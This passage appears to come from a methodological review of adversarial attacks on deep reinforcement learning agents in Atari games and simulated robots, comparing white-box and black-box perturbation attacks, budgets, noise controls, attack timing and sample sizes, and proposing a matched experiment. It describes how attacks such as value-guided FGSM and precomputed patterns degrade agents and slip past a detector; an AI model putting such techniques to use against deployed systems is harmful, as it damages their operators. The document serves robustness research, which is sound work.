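On HalfCheetah, agents trained against white-box adversaries scored 11% higher on average than those trained against black-box ones, but the difference doesn't reach the usual 5% significance threshold, even in a one-sided test. On Hopper, white-box adversaries did produce better agents than black-box ones, but training against black-box adversaries had made agents slightly worse than ordinary training. Casper and colleagues call the improvements "only modest". These tests measure how well an agent copes with unfamiliar physics, so white-box adversaries could still be much stronger attackers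 despite the weak results.

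## Whether published comparisons are matched

Zhang and colleagues picked each SA-RL adversary from 100 to 200 attempts, while Sun and colleagues picked each PA-AD adversary from 50. So even in the closest comparison of planning attackers, the two sides received different amounts of tuning. Most of the main studies have a similar mismatch or lack a control that would help interpret the result.

| | Huang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Inkawhich and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues (robots) | He and colleagues (Atari) |
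|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box and black-box attacks on the same victims and environments | yes | yes | no white-box attack | no white-box attack | yes | yes |
| Norm and ε | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, several values | ℓ∞, two values | ℓ∞ and ℓ2, five values | mostly ℓ2, several values | ℓ∞, one value per robot | ℓ2, 1.5 |
| Frames attacked | all | all, or all after the first k | all, or selected moments | all after the first 2 to 50 | all | all or selected, depending on the attack |
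| Cost of the surrogate | a full agent, up to 200 million steps | a full agent, or a copy of the victim | 5.3 million recorded steps | 500 recorded episodes | 100 recorded episodes for the imitator | a full agent, plus 40,000 recorded episodes for AAT |
| Queries to the victim | none | up to 14,112 per frame | none | none | whole episodes, to train SA-RL | none in the black-box condition |
| Training of an adversary | none | one white-box attack | none | none | 2 to 5 million steps in timed runs | five of the nine attacks |
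| Tuning | none beyond ε | number of frames and sampling rounds | one-step and multi-step versions | history length and network design | best of 50, or of 100 to 200 | several AAT settings |
| Repeats | 10 episodes, at most 3 victims | one number per attack, no spread | 10 episodes | 20 runs | 50 episodes, one victim per robot | 10 runs |
| Noise control | no | for reused patterns | victims trained on noisy screens | yes, at equal size | yes | not in the main tables |
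| Returns under attack | curves | tables in the 2022 version | curves | curves | tables | tables, with repeated means in three games |

The column for Sun and colleagues includes the results that they took from Zhang and colleagues.

### Which comparisons are fair

The best-matched comparisons run one attack twice within the same limit and change only the network that supplies the gradient. Huang and colleagues did this, as did Xiao and colleagues, who ran FGSM with gradients from the victim and from a surrogate, and Zhang and colleagues, who used MaxDiff on four simulated robots. The 2026 study of robot controllers made the comparison on a physical robot and added random perturbations as a control, but it had only five runs for each white-box attack.

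He et al. ran each of their nine attacks with and without access to the victim, which is the right design for measuring how much an attack loses without that access. However, the black-box condition withholds the weights, algorithm and architecture together, and only 118 of the 216 Atari pairs are usable because of repeated means.

Their ranking of the nine attacks is harder to trust because the perturbations differ in size. In their example images, AAT makes the smallest changes and the other attacks make clearly larger ones. If that holds throughout, the tables understate AAT's lead. Tuning, however, favors AAT, because they compared several versions of it, with different numbers of time scales and window lengths, and chose their defaults from the results. A fair ranking would require tuning the other eight attacks with a search of the same size.

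Comparisons between different kinds of attack are weaker evidence of how much access matters, because the attackers can also differ in aim or effort. The query and white-box attacks of Xiao and colleagues differ in aim, and SimBA and PGD in *SEBA* differ in effort.

Experimental setups differ in almost every respect from paper to paper. On Pong, transferred FGSM retained all of the white-box damage in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but only about 4% in He and colleagues'. An average of the two figures would describe neither experiment. Xiao and colleagues used surrogates with nearly the same design as the victim. The scores also covered different lengths of play: one victim scored 6 over its first 500 frames, and the other scored 19.8 over what appear to be whole games.

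Papers also describe each other's attackers inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues list Behzadan and Munir's attacker in a table as lacking the victim's weights and architecture, but their text describes an attacker who could periodically sample both. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) groups the attacks of Inkawhich and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues with methods that have to query the agent many times, although both attacks work from recordings and never query it. Anyone pooling results would have to check each experiment instead of relying on the labels.

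### Converting one budget into another

Some of the differences in budget disappear when the budgets are converted to a change per number. If an attacker spreads a change of ℓ2 length L evenly over d numbers, each number moves by L/√d. An Atari input has 28,224 numbers, so √d is 168, and the budget of 1.5 that He and colleagues set allows a change of about 0.009 per number. If the attacker spreads the whole budget over just one of the four frames, the divisor is 84 and each pixel can move by about 0.018.

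This assumes that brightness runs from 0 to 1. The network and preprocessing match those of Huang and colleagues, who scaled brightness to that range. If brightness ran from 0 to 255, the same budget would be about 0.000035 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, which seems too small. FGSM with the weights did 98% of the possible damage to the Pong agent trained with DQN, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments it did 74% with a limit nearly six times as large (0.0002). The agents differ, so this comparison supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

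Image size matters as much as the norm. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an A3C-trained Pong agent whose input was a single 42 × 42 pixel frame, with a sixteenth as many values as the usual Atari input. The perturbation sizes below assume that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that the perturbation is spread evenly across the input.

| Experiment | Numbers changed at one step | Size as stated | Change per number | ℓ2 length |
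|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 28,224 | ℓ∞, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Kos and Song | 1,764 | ℓ∞, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Pong | 7,056 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 0.0095 | 0.80 |
| He and colleagues | 28,224 | ℓ2, 1.5 | 0.0089 | 1.50 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Atari | 28,224 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.68 |

Kos and Song's per-pixel limit is five times that of Huang and colleagues, but the ℓ2 lengths are nearly equal. The last two rows are close in both columns. So if the limit of 1.5 also applied to FGSM, a smaller budget can't explain why transferred FGSM was so much less effective on Pong in He and colleagues' tests than in Xiao and colleagues' tests. The difference in surrogates is a more likely explanation.

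### Why equal norms do not make equal attacks

Converted budgets match only if the attacker spreads the change evenly across all pixels, which an ℓ2 budget doesn't require. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can instead turn two pixels from black to white and shift a third pixel by half the range. In Pong, two bright pixels in the right place may look like part of a ball. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.009 rules out such large changes to single pixels, even though changing every pixel by 0.009 gives the same ℓ2 length.

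Attacks also don't always use the full perturbation size they are allowed, so reporting only the limit can hide a real difference in size. Zhao and colleagues show a Pong perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 length of 0.62. Changing all 7,056 pixels by 0.01 would give an ℓ2 length of 0.84, so the perturbation uses only about 54% of the squared length available. One possible reason is that many pixels had a gradient of zero. Tekgul and colleagues found something similar with UAP-S, which searches for one small pattern that changes the victim's action in most situations. At the same limit, its patterns were smaller than those from FGSM.

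An attacker may also be unable to change every frame. Atari agents keep the last three frames in memory and combine them with the new one. Huang and colleagues use FGSM to change all four at every step. Tekgul and colleagues point out that this means rewriting the agent's memory, which requires far more control of the system than altering the incoming image. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker change only the newest frame. If the agent stores the altered frames, after four steps all four contain perturbations and the total length of the perturbation has doubled, from 0.8 to 1.6 in their Pong example. But the attacker computed each frame's perturbation at a different step and can't revise the older ones. Two attackers with the same ε can therefore differ in which frames they can change as well as in what they know.

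The timing of the changes can matter more than their number. With ε at 0.001, Kos and Song tried three ways of saving effort:

- FGSM on every tenth frame, with nothing in between, was not very effective.
- A new perturbation every tenth frame, reused on the frames in between, worked as well as a new one for every frame.
- FGSM on only those frames where the victim's value estimate exceeded 1.4 was very effective.

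The value estimate predicts future reward, so a high value in Pong suggests that the agent is about to score. The attack guided by this estimate altered about 120 frames per episode, and the attack on every tenth frame altered about 125. Both used the same norm and the same ε, but the value-guided attack did much more damage. An attacker who reads the victim's value network uses the weights to choose when to attack as well as which pixels to change. For a fair comparison, a black-box attacker would need its own value network, which it could train in the same environment.

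The size of a perturbation is also a poor guide to how easily a defender would notice the attack. When He and colleagues ran a detector called EPS-AD on 1,000 perturbed Pong states per attack, it caught 83% of those from FGSM but only 43% of those from AdvRL-GAN, even though AdvRL-GAN's changes were relatively large. If the budget is meant to keep the attack hidden, matching attacks on detection rate might make more sense than matching them on ε.

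### How much damage noise does

Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise early on, but not at equal sizes. Their noise added a random amount between 0 and β to each pixel. The table lists the size of this noise as a root mean square, which for FGSM is ε if every pixel changes.

| Perturbation on Pong | Root mean square change | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 | effective attack |
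| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 0.005 | effective attack |
| Noise, β = 0.02 | 0.012 | little effect |
| Noise, β = 0.05 | 0.029 | severe loss |

The mismatch gives the noise an advantage, so it strengthens the paper's conclusion that FGSM is far more efficient. Noise more than twice as large as the stronger FGSM attack barely hurt the agent. The noise that caused severe losses was 6 to 29 times as large as the FGSM perturbations. That fits the "order of magnitude" in the paper's introduction better than the "orders of magnitude" in its results, though weaker FGSM attacks might also have worked, which would make the ratio larger.

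Their noise has another flaw as a control. It only adds brightness, so three quarters of its squared size is a uniform brightening of the screen, and only one quarter varies from pixel to pixel. Brightness changes alone can harm an agent, as Korkmaz found on JamesBond. Moving each pixel up or down by ε at random would match FGSM more closely.

Tekgul and colleagues tested noise on nine Atari agents, covering three games and three training algorithms. At perturbation limits up to 0.01, noise did not significantly lower returns, while white-box FGSM lowered them by up to 100%.

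Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that noise of equal ℓ2 length did about as much damage as FGSM and PGD. They conclude that earlier attacks also beat noise only marginally and that random jamming should have been the baseline. The recommendation is good, but the claim about earlier attacks is too broad. Zhao and colleagues used a predictor trained on recordings for their own attacks and never ran one with the victim's weights. The results of Tekgul and colleagues contradict the claim for white-box FGSM.

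A black-box attack can have a high retained share even if it does barely more damage than noise. Suppose noise lowers the normalized return by 60%, a black-box attack by 62% and a white-box attack by 90% (invented numbers). The retained share is 69%, but the noise-adjusted share is only 2 points out of 30, or 7%. Secrecy seems to barely help if judged by the retained share, but to prevent nearly all the damage an attacker could do beyond that of noise if judged by the noise-adjusted share.

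Researchers also can't reuse another paper's noise control, because how much noise an agent tolerates evidently depends on how it was built and trained. Zhao and colleagues' Pong agent failed under changes of about 0.0095 per pixel, and noise was about as effective as the other methods. Tekgul and colleagues' Pong agents withstood noise up to 0.01.

### How much time the attacker has

An attack on a live system also has to finish in time. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and after subtracting the agent's own response time, Tekgul and colleagues calculate that the attacker has about 16 milliseconds per frame. They measured the following costs on Pong, on one computer, at ε = 0.01:

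| Attack, all with the victim's weights | Preparation | Time during play |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, new perturbation for each state | none | 1.3 to 2.1 ms |
| One pattern from the first frames of each episode | none | 5.3 to 7.2 s |
| The same method, computed before play | 5.3 to 7.2 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-S, computed before play | 11 to 42 s | 0.027 ms |

A precomputed pattern takes 0.027 ms to apply, while FGSM takes about 1.8 ms on average. The pattern is more than 60 times faster, but FGSM was already fast enough. The stronger reason to precompute is that the attacker can add a fixed pattern to each incoming frame without touching the agent's memory.

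The slow method in the table is the reused perturbation of Xiao and colleagues, who list it as fast enough for real time. But Tekgul and colleagues include the time needed to calculate the perturbation at the start of each episode. During that time, the game would have to stop or the attacker would miss 102 states on average. Query attacks face a tighter limit, since an attack that makes 14,112 queries per frame, one after another, would have to complete each in about 1.1 microseconds.

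Precomputing the pattern makes an attack somewhat weaker. UAP-S was the second most effective attack after FGSM in almost every Atari experiment, though it removed more than half of the return in all of them once ε reached 0.004. But on the simulated robot Walker2d, it did more damage than FGSM at limits of 0.12 and above. Every attacker in these experiments had the weights, so these results don't show whether patterns computed on a surrogate would work as well.

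Attack times measured in different papers aren't directly comparable either. He et al. report 5.3 ms for FGSM on Pong, but they used different hardware from Tekgul et al. They also say their FGSM uses gradients from multiple steps, so it may not be quite the one-step attack that Tekgul et al. timed. A comparison should either give both attackers unlimited time or hold both to the same limit. Otherwise, it may compare a white-box attack that needs the game paused while it computes with a black-box attack that could run on a live system.

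### What ten episodes can show

Many of these studies average over ten episodes or runs per condition. To see what that allows, suppose that a Pong victim plays ten games under a white-box attack and ten under a black-box attack, and that scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 8 points (invented numbers). The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

8 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 3.6 points

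With 18 degrees of freedom, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.1 standard errors each way, or about ±7.5 points. If the victim scores 20 without an attack, it can lose at most 41 points, so the interval is about ±18 percentage points of normalized return drop. A measured gap of 15 percentage points would therefore be compatible with no gap.

The researchers would need about 120 games per condition to narrow the interval to ±5 percentage points. They could use fewer if both attackers faced the same random starting conditions, because luck at the start would partly cancel out. Zhao and colleagues found that an attack's success depends heavily on where it begins, since it is hard to make an agent fail when it is far from any hazard. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired games, ten pairs would give about ±5.7 points instead of ±7.5. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because two attacked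 games soon diverge.

A standard deviation of 8 is fairly high. The largest spread that He and colleagues report for Pong is 3.56. If that is a standard deviation over ten runs, the same calculation gives about ±3.3 points of score, or 8 percentage points. This margin is still larger than several of the gaps in their tables. Spreads tend to shrink near the best and worst possible scores, so the middle of the range, where a gap can be largest, needs the most episodes.

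Running more episodes doesn't help if the result depends on which victim the researchers trained. Suppose the true gap varies between victims trained from different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A thousand episodes against one victim would measure that victim's gap precisely but would be little help in predicting the next one's. Even if each victim's gap were measured perfectly, the interval for the average gap would be about ±37 points with three victims and about ±11 with ten. Huang and colleagues had at most three victims per game and algorithm, and Sun and colleagues had one per robot.

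Picking the best of many adversaries also creates a bias. If 100 adversaries are equally strong and each gets a noisy test score, the winner will look about 2.5 standard errors stronger than it is. Over ten Pong games with a standard deviation of 8 points per game, that is more than 6 points. Testing the winner again on new episodes removes the bias.

### The smallest experiment that would separate the items

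A matched experiment could use one Atari game and ten DQN victims. Each victim would get five surrogate networks, which can reuse its stored experience, and each surrogate would supply the gradient for the same attack.

| Source of the perturbation | What the attacker lacks | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's own network | nothing | the reference for white-box damage |
| Surrogate A: the victim's experience, architecture and algorithm, new starting weights | weights | own network minus A: the weights |
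| Surrogate B: like A, but learns from its own games | weights, training data | A minus B: the training data |
| Surrogate C: like A, with another architecture | weights, architecture | A minus C: the architecture |
| Surrogate D: like A, with another algorithm that can learn from stored experience | weights, algorithm | A minus D: the algorithm |
| Surrogate E: differs in all of these | all four | own network minus E: the total gap |
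| Random signs | everything | damage that needs no knowledge |

Surrogate E shows whether the total gap equals the sum of the four separate gaps. If the total is much larger, an attacker can make up for one missing item but not for several at once.

Every source should perturb the same frames, under the same norm, at six values of ε that range from almost no white-box damage to saturation. Every attacker should get the same number of tuning attempts, on victims that don't appear in the final test. With 50 episodes for each combination, the experiment takes 7 × 6 × 10 × 50 = 21,000 games. It requires 60 agents (ten victims and 50 surrogates), plus a few more for tuning. Huang and colleagues trained 60 for their 2017 study.

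Surrogate A learns only from another agent's experience, so it may play worse than the agent that collected it. A poor player may make a poor surrogate regardless of the information it has about the victim. The researchers should therefore train A on the experience in the original order and report every surrogate's own score. If A plays much worse than B, the difference between them doesn't measure the value of the data.

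Ten victims would be enough to detect a gap of 20 points but probably not one of 5. The results would hold only for the attack tested. Adding a multi-step attack would double the number of games without requiring new surrogates, while a trained adversary would need its own training runs. Query access needs a separate test in which the attacker estimates the gradient of the same loss with increasing numbers of queries at a fixed ε. A few dozen frames per victim would be enough to see how quickly the estimate approaches the true gradient.
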